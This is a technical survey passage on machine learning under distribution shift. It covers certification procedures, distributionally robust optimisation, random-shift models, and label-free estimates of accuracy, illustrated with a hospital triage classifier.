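PQ learning does not guarantee that any minimum share of deployment patients will get an answer. An operator may need such a guarantee, for instance because there are only enough nurses to handle 40% of arrivals. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, August 2026) studies a procedure that must certify both that the model answers at least a share β of deployment inputs and that at most a share α of those answers are wrong. If it cannot certify both, it refuses.

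They assume covariate shift with a bounded density ratio w, but the model can be of any kind, and its class need not contain a good rule. The procedure considers a list of confidence thresholds, fixed in advance. Let s(x) be 1 if the model answers at a given threshold, and let ℓ be its 0-1 loss. The share of wrong answers is at most α exactly when

E_Q[ s(x)(ℓ − α) ] = E_P[ w(x) s(x)(ℓ − α) ] ≤ 0.

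For each threshold, the procedure uses labelled training data and estimated weights to compute an upper confidence limit on this average, which must be below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights. It also uses unlabelled deployment inputs to compute a lower confidence limit on the share of inputs answered, which must be at least β. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, it returns the one with the highest certified share.

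Some values of β are unachievable with any amount of data. With α at 10%, the triage classifier can answer for all of group A (30% of arrivals) and for group B patients who make up another 15%. The errors are then 0.3 × 5% + 0.15 × 20% = 4.5% of arrivals, which is 10% of the 45% who get an answer. If nothing else distinguishes the patients in group B, the classifier cannot answer for 60% of arrivals without exceeding α. As β approaches the highest achievable share, the number of labelled and unlabelled examples needed grows as the inverse square of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes four times as many of each.

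The weights are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues prove that if the analyst knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no valid procedure can reliably certify every feasible case, however large the samples. Their procedure therefore assumes that the inputs fall into cells, chosen in advance, within which the ratio is constant. If the cells were groups A and B, the procedure would average over the heart condition and underestimate the error. It issued false certificates in a simulation that Liu and colleagues designed to break the assumption in this way.

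When its assumptions hold, the procedure is valid but extremely conservative. In 1,024 simulated settings, the version given the true weights issued certificates in 583 and the version with estimated weights in only 8, and neither issued a false certificate. A naive method that used its estimates without a margin issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and its false certificates were statistically significant in 662. In one setting, certifying reliably took about 16,000 samples with known weights and about a million with estimated weights.

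Liu and colleagues also tested the procedure on two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which answered questions about passages of text. The labelled examples were based on Wikipedia and the deployment questions on news articles. They required each model to answer at least 60% of questions, with at most 10% of those answers wrong. The procedure refused to certify either model in any of its 1,000 runs. Judging by the deployment labels, which were checked later, the models could have answered only about 5% and 21% of questions at that error rate, so the refusals were right. This is weak evidence for the procedure, since it refuses nearly everything. The naive method was more dangerous, because it certified Llama in 99.9% of runs even though about 28% of Llama's answers were wrong.

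For the maternity ward, the density ratio is infinite, so this procedure has no guarantee, but a PQ learner does. PQ learning is of little use when every rule in the class makes many mistakes.

### The distance to large neural networks

The efficient TDS algorithms cover halfspaces, small decision trees and similar rules, and they assume normal or uniform training inputs. The inputs of large networks are far from either distribution. An analyst could treat the last layer of a network as a fixed set of features and apply the halfspace results to those, but even if the features were normally distributed, there would be too many moments to check. With 100 features there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4, and with 1,000 there are about 42 billion.

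Rejectron fails on large networks for a different reason. A network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so with a billion weights, √(d/n) stays above 1 until there are more than a billion labelled examples. A class of networks this flexible usually contains one that matches the trained network's predictions on the whole training sample and reverses them on the deployment sample, even if the distribution hasn't shifted. Rejectron would count that network as a rival and abstain on nearly everyone.

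Some researchers still search for rival classifiers but drop the guarantee on individual predictions. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a shift is likely to hurt the model. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert over many steps and can stop when their surroundings become unfamiliar.

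Among the methods with a proof, only certify-or-refuse can already be applied to a large network without modifying it, because it uses just the model's confidence scores and errors. Its guarantee then depends entirely on the choice of cells, and there is no obvious way to choose them for a language model's inputs.

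## Planning for the worst shift or for a random one

A hospital that has to choose a classifier before any new patients arrive has no deployment sample to reweight, certify or reject, but it can still decide how large a shift to prepare for. A shift of a given size does more harm the more it favors cases the classifier gets wrong. One approach in this section assumes the worst shift of that size, and the other assumes a random one.

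Let w(x, y) be the density ratio of whole examples, so that it reflects changes in the labels as well as the inputs. Its average over P is 1, so

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Cov_P(w, ℓ) = corr(w, ℓ) · sd(w) · sd(ℓ).

The triage classifier has a training error of 8%, so its 0-1 loss has a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92), or 27.1 percentage points. Suppose w has a variance of 0.25, and so a standard deviation of 0.5. This happens, for example, when group B doubles from 20% to 40% of patients and nothing else changes. Any shift of this size changes the error by 13.6 points times the correlation between w and the loss. In the group B example, the correlation is 0.22, so the error rises by 3 points to 11%.

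### Minimising the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) assumes the worst correlation within the limits the analyst sets. The analyst picks a set U of possible deployment distributions, and the learner picks the model f with the smallest worst-case risk, max over Q in U of R_Q(f).

If U contains every Q whose density ratio is at most C, the worst-case error is the density-ratio bound, or 28% for C = 3.5. If U instead contains every Q for which w has a variance of at most 0.25, the worst case has a correlation of 1 between w and the error, which gives an error of 8% + 13.6% = 21.6%. In that case, every misclassified patient becomes 2.7 times as common, and everyone else becomes 15% rarer.

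Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study sets that limit an f-divergence, which is the average over P of some convex function of w. The function (w − 1)²/2 gives half the variance, and w log w gives the KL divergence. Searching over all the distributions in such a set looks hopeless, but the problem has a dual form that involves only P. If V is the largest variance allowed, the worst-case risk is

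min over η of { √(1 + V) · √( E_P[ (ℓ − η)₊² ] ) + η },

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it doesn't. The learner can replace the expectation with a sample average and minimise over η and the model's parameters together. If the loss is convex in the parameters, so is the whole problem.

The dual form shows that protecting against shift means controlling the largest losses. Losses below η don't count, and squaring gives extra weight to those far above it. In the example, the best η is −0.46, which is below every possible loss, so all patients count. As V grows, η rises and the examples with small losses stop counting.

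This protection can require much more data. With a limit on the variance, the gap between the learned model's worst-case risk and the best achievable shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. A limit on the average of w^1.25 permits more extreme weights. The gap then shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/5), and halving it takes 32 times as many examples. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on these rates in general.

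### Choosing the set

With 0-1 loss, an f-divergence set does not change which classifier is best. The worst-case error depends only on the overall error rate and never falls as that rate rises, so ERM already minimises it. DRO can make a difference if the loss takes more than two values, as log loss does, or if the analyst restricts the kinds of shift in U.

One such restriction lets U contain every mixture of two known groups, A and B, while keeping the distribution within each group fixed. The worst-case error is then the higher of the two groups' errors. The table applies both sets to the three classifiers from the original triage example, which all have 8% training error.

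| Error on A | Error on B | Worst case, variance up to 0.25 | Worst mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 21.6% | 20% |
| 0% | 40% | 21.6% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 21.6% | 10% |

A hospital that expects only its mix of groups to change should choose the third classifier, but the f-divergence set gives no reason to prefer that classifier. However, the group guarantee fails if something changes within a group, as when the unrecorded heart condition became more common in group B. An f-divergence set also covers that kind of change, as long as the change is within the size limit, and can be used without a record of who belongs to which group.

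Neither set covers kinds of patient that never appeared in training, such as those from the new maternity ward. For them an analyst can use a Wasserstein ball, which limits the average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. If moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most L, the worst case over a ball of radius r is at most R_P(f) + L·r. This bound works for smooth losses but not for 0-1 loss, which jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite L. Duchi and Namkoong add that the optimisation is tractable only in restricted cases, and that most guarantees concern balls that shrink as the sample grows, which protect against sampling error instead of a shift.

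The practitioner also has to choose the size of the set. Duchi and Namkoong say that how to do this in general is an open question. As a heuristic, they suggest splitting the training data unevenly, for example by label or by loss, and using the differences between the parts as a guide to future shifts.

### The charge of conservatism

The usual complaint about DRO is that it protects against shifts that nobody expects. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give a simple example. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and we want an interval for its mean that remains valid under any shift with a KL divergence of up to δ. The interval has to extend √(2δ) further on each side, however large the sample. At δ = 0.005, which is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the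 time, the extra width on each side is 0.1 standard deviations. Many effects in medicine and social science are about that small, so a shift of this size in the worst direction could cancel them.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann make the analysis less pessimistic by letting only one variable's distribution change, while the conditional distribution of everything else given that variable stays fixed. In a regression of savings rates, the coefficient on the share of the population under 15 was negative. They estimate that it would stay below about −0.2 even if the distribution of disposable income shifted by a KL divergence of 0.5, a hundred times the coin's divergence. If only the distribution of the inputs changes and the linear model is correct, the coefficient cannot change. This follows from Buja and colleagues' definition of a well-specified model.

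In experiments on unfamiliar subpopulations and other hard cases, Duchi and Namkoong found that DRO often lowered losses on the difficult examples but made average performance moderately worse. They acknowledge that DRO won't necessarily beat ERM when the actual shift isn't the worst one.

### Many small random changes

The opposite assumption is that the shift has no particular direction. From one year to the next, a hospital might have a new receptionist, a colder winter, a rerouted bus line and many other small changes. Each makes some kinds of patient slightly more common and others slightly rarer, regardless of which ones the classifier gets wrong.

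Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, build a model of this as follows.

1. Divide all possible examples (x, y) into m cells that are equally likely under Q.
2. Give each cell an independent, positive random weight W with mean 1.
3. Rescale the weights so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is P, from which the training examples come.

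The shift is called dense because it affects every part of the distribution, including P(y|x), while covariate shift is called sparse. In large samples, it makes no difference whether P is a perturbed version of Q or Q is a perturbed version of P.

The main result is a distributional central limit theorem. Take any function φ of an example with finite variance, such as age, pulse or the classifier's loss. If there are many cells, the difference between its average in the training sample and its expected value in deployment is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

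(1/n + Var(W)/m) · Var(φ).

The 1/n term is ordinary sampling error, and the Var(W)/m term comes from the shift. The same factor applies to every φ, so the hospital can estimate how much the classifier's error is likely to have changed from how much other averages have changed.

Now give the cells the same amount of reweighting as before. With 100 cells, a weight variance of 0.25 and 10,000 training patients, the factor is 0.0001 + 0.0025 = 0.0026. The 95% interval for the deployment error is

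8% ± 1.96 × √0.0026 × 27.1% = 8% ± 2.7 points.

Sampling error alone would give ±0.5 points, and even an unlimited number of training patients would hardly narrow the 2.7-point margin. The worst case for the same variance was 13.6 points above the training error. One standard deviation of the random shift is a tenth of that, because the correlation between random weights on m cells and the loss is typically only 1/√m. The random model's advantage therefore depends entirely on the number of independent changes. With 10,000 cells, the shift would typically move the error by a hundredth of the worst case.

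The calculation treats eight of the cells as entirely misclassified and the other 92 as entirely correct. If every cell had an 8% error rate, reweighting the cells would not change the overall error rate. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the cells become so small that φ is nearly constant within each.

Changes in P(y|x) are larger for rarer kinds of patient, because the changes are averaged over fewer cells. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's formula gives an interval of 20% ± 8.9 percentage points for the error on group B.

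The 95% refers to repeated draws of both the shift and the sample, so about one deployment in twenty would fall outside the interval even if the model were exactly right. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds with high probability for each Q separately, and it does not protect against someone who chooses Q.

### Estimating the strength of the shift and testing the model

The hospital needs to know only the ratio between m and Var(W), and Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann give two ways to estimate it. One can be used if the hospital knows the average age, pulse and so on of its new patients. For each feature, it divides the gap between the training and deployment averages by the feature's standard deviation and squares the result, then it averages these squares across features. In the example a typical gap is 0.05 standard deviations, so if ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the average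 age would typically differ by about a year. Twenty uncorrelated features would be enough to estimate the typical gap to within about 30%.

The other way needs no deployment data. It compares several estimates of the same quantity, such as a drug's effect in subpopulations where theory predicts the effect should be equal. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, the excess indicates the strength of the shift.

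With labelled data from several hospitals, the analyst can also weight whole hospitals so that their combined feature averages come as close as possible to those in deployment. The remaining mismatch sets the width of the interval. Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the weighting on US income data, starting with a sample from California and gradually adding data from Puerto Rico. They matched the shares of about 500 occupations. When the target was Washington state, ordinary training and importance weighting of individuals both got worse as Puerto Rican data were added, while their method gave those data almost no weight and stayed accurate. This is good evidence for the weighting but not for the assumption that shifts are random, because Wang and colleagues had traced most of the failure of California-trained models in Puerto Rico to a single plausible cause, English proficiency.

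A quantile-quantile plot gives a more direct test. The analyst divides each feature's gap by its sampling error, sorts the results and plots them against the values expected from a standard normal distribution. The points lie on a line of slope 1 if there is no shift, and on a steeper straight line if the shift is random and dense. A curve, or a few points far from the line, suggests a more specific change. Jeong and Rothenhäusler found roughly normal gaps when they compared gene activity in the brain's cortex with that in other tissues, using 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of genes.

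### Predicting conditional shift from the inputs

If one factor governs every average, a change in the inputs should predict the size of the change in P(y|x), which cannot be measured without labels. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested this on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, covering 25 hypotheses, 65 sites and 680 individual studies. For each pair of sites, they constructed a 95% interval for the second site's result, using the full data from the first site but only the participants' characteristics from the second. They then checked whether the interval contained that result.

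Intervals computed by assuming no shift contained the result too rarely. Adjusting for age, education, political ideology and other recorded characteristics did not fix this, and sometimes made coverage worse, because the adjustment did not account for any change in P(y|x).

Jin and colleagues then measured both kinds of shift in standard deviations. They measured the input shift as the root mean square of the standardised gaps between the two sites. For the conditional shift, they took the difference in results that remained after adjusting for the inputs and divided it by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the inputs don't explain. The conditional shift was usually smaller than the input shift, and it tended to be larger where the input shift was larger.

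This need not conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues that conditional shift causes most large falls in accuracy, because the two findings use different units. In the triage example, the difference between groups A and B accounts for a standard deviation of 6 points in the loss, and the remaining variation accounts for 26.5. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each would therefore change the error by 0.3 points through the input shift and by 1.3 points through the conditional shift. Jin and colleagues found that without the rescaling, the input shift did not reliably limit the conditional shift.

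The simplest interval assumes that the conditional shift is no larger than the input shift. It reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and was much narrower than a worst-case interval based on KL divergence, which also reached 95%. Setting the limits from results for other hypotheses instead kept coverage close to 95% and gave intervals nearly as narrow as those that use the true relative sizes of the two shifts.

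*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) explains in the appendix to its preprint that the first set of worst-case intervals used outcomes from the target sites, which an analyst would not have. Those intervals used a single limit for each hypothesis, set near the largest divergence between any two sites, while the paper's own intervals adapted to each pair. Some of the difference in width may come from that choice. But the worst-case intervals were also much wider when both methods used only data that would be available in practice.

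The random-shift model doesn't fully explain the success of the simplest interval. Under the model, with many recorded inputs, the ratio of conditional to input shift behaves like a normal variable with a standard deviation of at most 1, so a limit of 1 could hold as little as 68% of the time. The higher coverage seen in these experiments might not carry over to a hospital's error rates. Jin and colleagues also suggest limits based on normal quantiles multiplied by a constant such as 0.75. For 95% coverage, this gives a more cautious limit of about 1.5.

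### Data from many periods, or only averages

Two extensions use the same model to decide how much to rely on older or more distant data. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, let each cell's weight change over time and choose how much each past period should count in training. Recent periods resemble the next one more closely, but using only those leaves fewer examples. If sampling error dominates, it is best to pool all the periods. If the shift dominates, it is best to emphasise the latest period or to let the influence of older data decay exponentially, depending on how the weights evolve. These are all common rules of thumb, and the model gives conditions under which each is best. The method improved predictions on a benchmark of dated yearbook photographs and outperformed the standard weightings on stock-market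 volatility and New York taxi rides.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, consider an analyst who has individual records from one population but only group averages from the other, perhaps for privacy reasons. Their method, SAGE, first trains a model on the individual records. It then uses the differences in group averages to estimate how the deployment loss would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters part of the way towards the implied optimum. With n_s individual records and averages based on n_t deployment records, the best fraction of a full step is

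γ = (1/n_s + Var(W)/m) / (1/n_s + Var(W)/m + 1/n_t).

In the example, with 10,000 training patients and averages over 300 new ones, γ is 0.44. An analyst who ignored the shift would set γ to 0.03 and hardly use the new information.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler predicted blood lead levels from survey data collected at least ten years earlier. With averages from 800 people, SAGE reduced the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.074, while the version that ignored the shift reduced it to 0.083. With averages from only ten people, SAGE reached 0.085 and the other version 0.106. To predict hospital payments, they adjusted the last layer of a neural network trained on Californian data. The error fell by 26–39% in three Midwestern states but hardly changed in two others, Indiana and Missouri.

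The diagnostic plots supported the random model for sales at different stores, but for blood lead, some of the longest gaps between surveys produced a pronounced S-shaped curve. SAGE still improved the predictions there, though the validity of its confidence intervals depends on the random model being right.

### When randomness is an unsafe assumption

A shift with a single cause behaves like one with very few cells, however many patients it affects. Suppose the unrecorded heart condition spreads from 4% of all patients to 13.8%, and the proportions among everyone else stay the same. The classifier errs on 60% of patients who have the condition, so its overall error rises from 8% to 13.3%. The weights again have a variance of 0.25, as in the other cases:

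| Shift with weight variance 0.25 | Correlation with the loss | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 21.6% |
| Heart condition spreads | 0.39 | 13.3% |
| Group B doubles | 0.22 | 11% |
| Random over 100 cells | within ±0.2, 95% of the time | 5.3% to 10.7%, including sampling error |

Estimating the strength of the shift from the inputs would not correct the interval. All the patients with the condition are in group B, so that group's share rises from 20% to 28%. If the hospital records 20 uncorrelated features and only group membership moves, the estimate gives an interval of about 8% ± 2.5 points, far below the true error. The only warning is in the plot, where one feature has moved much further than the rest. If the condition were equally common in both groups, that feature would not move either, and the plot would show no warning.

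Shifts caused by deliberate choices are also not random. Jin and colleagues exclude cases where one site recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people, or where researchers change the experiment itself. In another dataset, whose participant pools had been chosen to be diverse, the input shift still exceeded the conditional shift, probably because the researchers had varied things they could observe. It is more dangerous when a hospital selects patients so that their recorded characteristics match the training data exactly, because the inputs then show no shift, however much the things it didn't record have changed.

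People who adapt to the model also break the assumption, because their behaviour depends on its outputs. If patients learn that reporting chest pain gets them seen sooner, more non-urgent patients will report it, even if they mean no harm, and the classifier is likely to flag them wrongly. The weights become correlated with the loss because the behaviour that gets patients seen sooner also causes the classifier's errors. A correlation of just over 0.2 is enough to move the error outside the random interval. In a case like this, the hospital should work out the worst case over the specific responses it can foresee, such as a doubling in reports of chest pain.

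## Estimating accuracy in practice from unlabelled deployment data

Once new patients arrive, the hospital can use their records instead of planning for a hypothetical shift, but it may wait months for the correct labels. Several procedures estimate the model's error rate from unlabelled records, and most of them work on networks of any size. They all need an assumption that the hospital cannot confirm from those records.

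### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. The simplest estimate of deployment accuracy is the average confidence over the new inputs. Suppose the triage classifier's confidence averages 95% in group A and 80% in group B, the same as its accuracy in each. Over the deployment mix, it averages 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5%, so the estimated error is 15.5%, which equals the true error.

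This works if the model is calibrated in deployment, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Networks are often overconfident, so analysts first apply temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores (logits) by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out training data. The constant may be wrong after a shift. If the hospital also revises its rules for urgency, the estimate stays at 15.5%, but the true error is 22.5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that P(y|x) stays the same.

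Other estimators use the same confidence scores differently:

- **Difference of confidences** takes the accuracy on held-out training data and subtracts the fall in average confidence. A constant amount of overconfidence cancels out.
- **Thresholded confidence** finds the threshold below which the share of held-out training examples equals the training error, then reports the share of deployment inputs below it. This assumes that the low-confidence share and the error rate change together. In the triage example, the 8% least confident training patients might all be in group B, where they would make up 40% of the group. The estimate would then be 0.7 × 40% = 28%, nearly twice the true error.
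- **Optimal transport** measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to reproduce the label frequencies seen in training. If a classifier suddenly flags 40% of patients as urgent instead of 20%, the excess counts as error. During a real epidemic, that would be a mistake.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that a transport estimator was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels, with most errors below 10 percentage points. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately, which helps when some classes are rare and allows estimates of measures other than accuracy.

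### Accuracy on the line

Another group of methods grew out of an unexpected result from around 2019, when researchers rebuilt the test sets of well-known image benchmarks, closely following the original procedures. Models scored substantially lower on the new images, but their accuracy there increased almost linearly with their accuracy on the original ones.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how general this was with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. They put accuracies on the probit scale, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. On this scale, the relation was

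Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(training accuracy) + b,

with "training accuracy" measured on held-out data. The line explained over 98% of the variation for satellite photographs from later years and for several new versions of standard benchmarks. More data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

No theorem requires models' accuracies before and after a shift to fall on a line, and on some datasets they don't. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where the models that did better before the shift did worse after it. In such cases, selecting models by their original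 accuracy misses the best ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the same reversal by combining noisy labels, misleading features and networks that fit every training label exactly. The usual positive relation returned when training stopped early.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports similar relations between language models' losses on different datasets. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect. A line fitted to models trained on one collection of text may therefore be wrong for a model trained on another.

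Results are less regular for models that people use. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% on ordinary images to 75% on mildly shifted ones and 59% on harder ones. Prompting Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the harder images from 57% to 69%, but lowered it on the milder ones from 77% to 69%, so the prompt alone can change how much accuracy a model loses. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Accuracy "before the shift" is also hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet.

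### Replacing labels with agreement

Fitting the accuracy line requires deployment labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how often two independently trained networks give the same prediction, which needs no labels. When accuracy followed a line, this agreement rate followed one with nearly the same slope and intercept, so it can be used to estimate the accuracy line.

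The simple version of their method fits the agreement line and applies it to each model's held-out training accuracy. A better version also uses each model's own agreement in deployment. Write z_P(f) and z_Q(f) for the probit accuracies of model f in training and deployment, and s_P(f, g) and s_Q(f, g) for the probit agreements of two models. Averaging the accuracy line over f and g gives

[z_Q(f) + z_Q(g)]/2 = a · [z_P(f) + z_P(g)]/2 + b.

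If agreement follows the same line, then b = s_Q(f, g) − a · s_P(f, g). Substituting this gives

[z_Q(f) + z_Q(g)]/2 = s_Q(f, g) + a · { [z_P(f) + z_P(g)]/2 − s_P(f, g) }.

The analyst can compute everything on the right-hand side of the equation without deployment labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models are enough to solve for their three accuracies. With more models, the analyst can use least squares.

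This estimate assumes that the accuracy line and the agreement line coincide. Baek and colleagues observed this for neural networks but did not prove it, and it did not hold for other kinds of model, such as random forests. The match was also only approximate on CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt image benchmark, where the accuracy line gives 84% and the agreement line 88% for a model with 95% accuracy on the original data.

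The result is an estimate rather than a bound, so it can err in either direction. The average error was 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 and between 0.3 and 2.1 points on seven other datasets where accuracy followed a line. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the linear relationship was weak and the error was about 5 points. Thresholded confidence was off by about 12 points on both.

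A weak agreement line is a sign that the method may fail, but a strong one doesn't prove that it works. If every network misses patients with the unrecorded heart condition, they agree with each other and are all wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a related problem in models that relied on misleading features. Their agreement followed a curve above their accuracy curve, so estimates based on agreement were too optimistic.

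Independent errors are harder to get with large pretrained models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of one model and found that changing the order or selection of the training data left their errors too similar, so the copies agreed too often after the shift. Starting each copy with a different random final layer worked better. For an image model on corrupted pictures, it cut the average relative error of the accuracy estimates from 37% to 15%. These experiments used older models such as GPT-2 and CLIP, but any set of copies from one base model could have the same problem.

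### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

An analyst who wants a cautious figure can look for the most damaging labels that a simple rule could produce. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define, for two classifiers,

Δ(f, g) = Q(f ≠ g) − P(f ≠ g).

If g is the true labelling rule, Δ is the rise in the error of f, so

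R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f, truth).

The truth is unknown, so they train a critic g that agrees with f on training inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on deployment inputs. They then assume that Δ(f, truth) ≤ Δ(f, g), which gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Δ(f, g).

Held-out training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to estimate the right-hand side. Each of the n_P training examples contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the estimate, and each of the n_Q deployment inputs contributes 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, adding

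√[ (2/n_P + 1/(2n_Q)) · ln(1/δ) ]

makes the bound hold with probability at least 1 − δ, if the assumption is true. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1%, this margin is 3.4 points.

The largest possible Δ(f, g) is the discrepancy from the three-term bound, but the assumption about the critic replaces the joint error λ. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that this assumption is equivalent to their bound, apart from sampling error. They defend it by arguing that nobody chose the true labels to make f fail, whereas the critic is trained to do exactly that.

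The bound can still be false. After the triage hospital revised its rules, no rule in the class had a discrepancy above 10 points, so the bound would be 8% + 10% = 18% before the sampling margin, but the true error was 22.5%. In a richer class, the discrepancy could be 50 points, which would raise the bound to 58%. A richer class of critics therefore makes the bound more likely to hold but can make it too loose to be useful.

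Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which see either the features from the network's last layer or only its logits. They tested both on 11 image datasets covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and medicine, with δ = 1%:

| Method | Average gap between estimated and true error | True error no higher than estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% of cases |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% |
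| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% |
| Disagreement bound, features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Same, without the sampling margin | 8.3 points | 76% |

The confidence methods' estimates were closer on average but usually too optimistic, and more so as the true error rose. The bound from logits failed in only about 1% of cases. It was loose partly because of small samples. Some shifts had only 68 deployment images, and at that size the sampling margin alone is at least 18 points.

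The table excludes domain-adversarial networks. Their training removes the differences that a critic needs, and the bound from logits failed for them in 25% of cases.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten the bound where training and deployment data overlap. There, the original critic has to agree and disagree with f on similar inputs, which can make it needlessly pessimistic. Split the rise in error into two parts:

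R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (rise from overlapping inputs) + (rise from all other inputs).

Mishra and Liu assume that the first part is zero or negative, and that a critic's discrepancy on the other inputs is at least as large as the second part. Adding that discrepancy to the training error gives the new bound. In practice, they weight the disagreement loss on each deployment input by a domain classifier's probability that the input came from deployment, so disagreement on inputs that resemble the training data has little effect on the critic's objective.

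They repeated the comparison on largely the same image benchmarks and added a dataset of online comments. With critics trained on logits, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of cases where the bound failed rose from 1.1% to 6.6%. When the new bound failed and the old one held, the new bound understated the error by only about 2.5 points on average.

The first assumption is doubtful whenever a difficult kind of input becomes more common. In the original triage example, both groups occur in both samples. If all patients count as overlapping, the assumption implies that the error stays at or below 8%, but the error actually rises to 15.5%. The gradual weights should reduce this problem, since group B would keep about 78% of its weight. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid false reassurance should still prefer the original bound.

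### Models with equal accuracy that fail differently

Part of the difficulty is that held-out accuracy doesn't determine which model training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. For example, the three triage classifiers all had 8% training error, but their deployment errors were 3%, 15.5% and 28%.

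D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated images averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings.

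They found the same problem in a model for detecting eye disease. Ten versions, again differing only by seed, varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on images from familiar cameras. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one, so recalibrating on data from the familiar cameras could not have shown which of the two to trust.

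With underspecification, some copies of a model may be fine, but the standard test can't identify them. If the training data reward the wrong feature instead, every copy should fail in much the same way. The remedy for underspecification is to test each finished model under the conditions it will meet, such as a new camera, rather than approve the training procedure once.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a looser example, comparing eight models on three benchmarks. Among models within one point of each other in accuracy, those whose reasoning steps matched the images better lost 4–7% less under shift. These models were trained with different procedures, so they differed in more than the seed.

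### Confidence and abstention under growing shift

If a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, the hospital could at least send uncertain cases to a nurse. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tested this on seven engineering datasets, using 12 methods that produce intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values. Without shift, intervals from the conformal methods, which set interval widths from errors on held-out data, contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under a mild shift, intervals from an ensemble of networks contained 91% on average but only 81% in its worst subgroup. Under a severe shift, the averages for the 11 methods that always give an interval ranged from 40% to 75%.

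The twelfth method reweights its held-out errors to match the deployment data and can abstain. It abstained on 85% of the severely shifted inputs. Its answers on the rest were mostly reliable, but when predicting concrete strength it answered only 3% of the inputs, and its intervals contained the true value for 67% of those. Tuning did not help. Improvements on training data predicted improvements under mild shift but had almost no correlation with results under severe shift.

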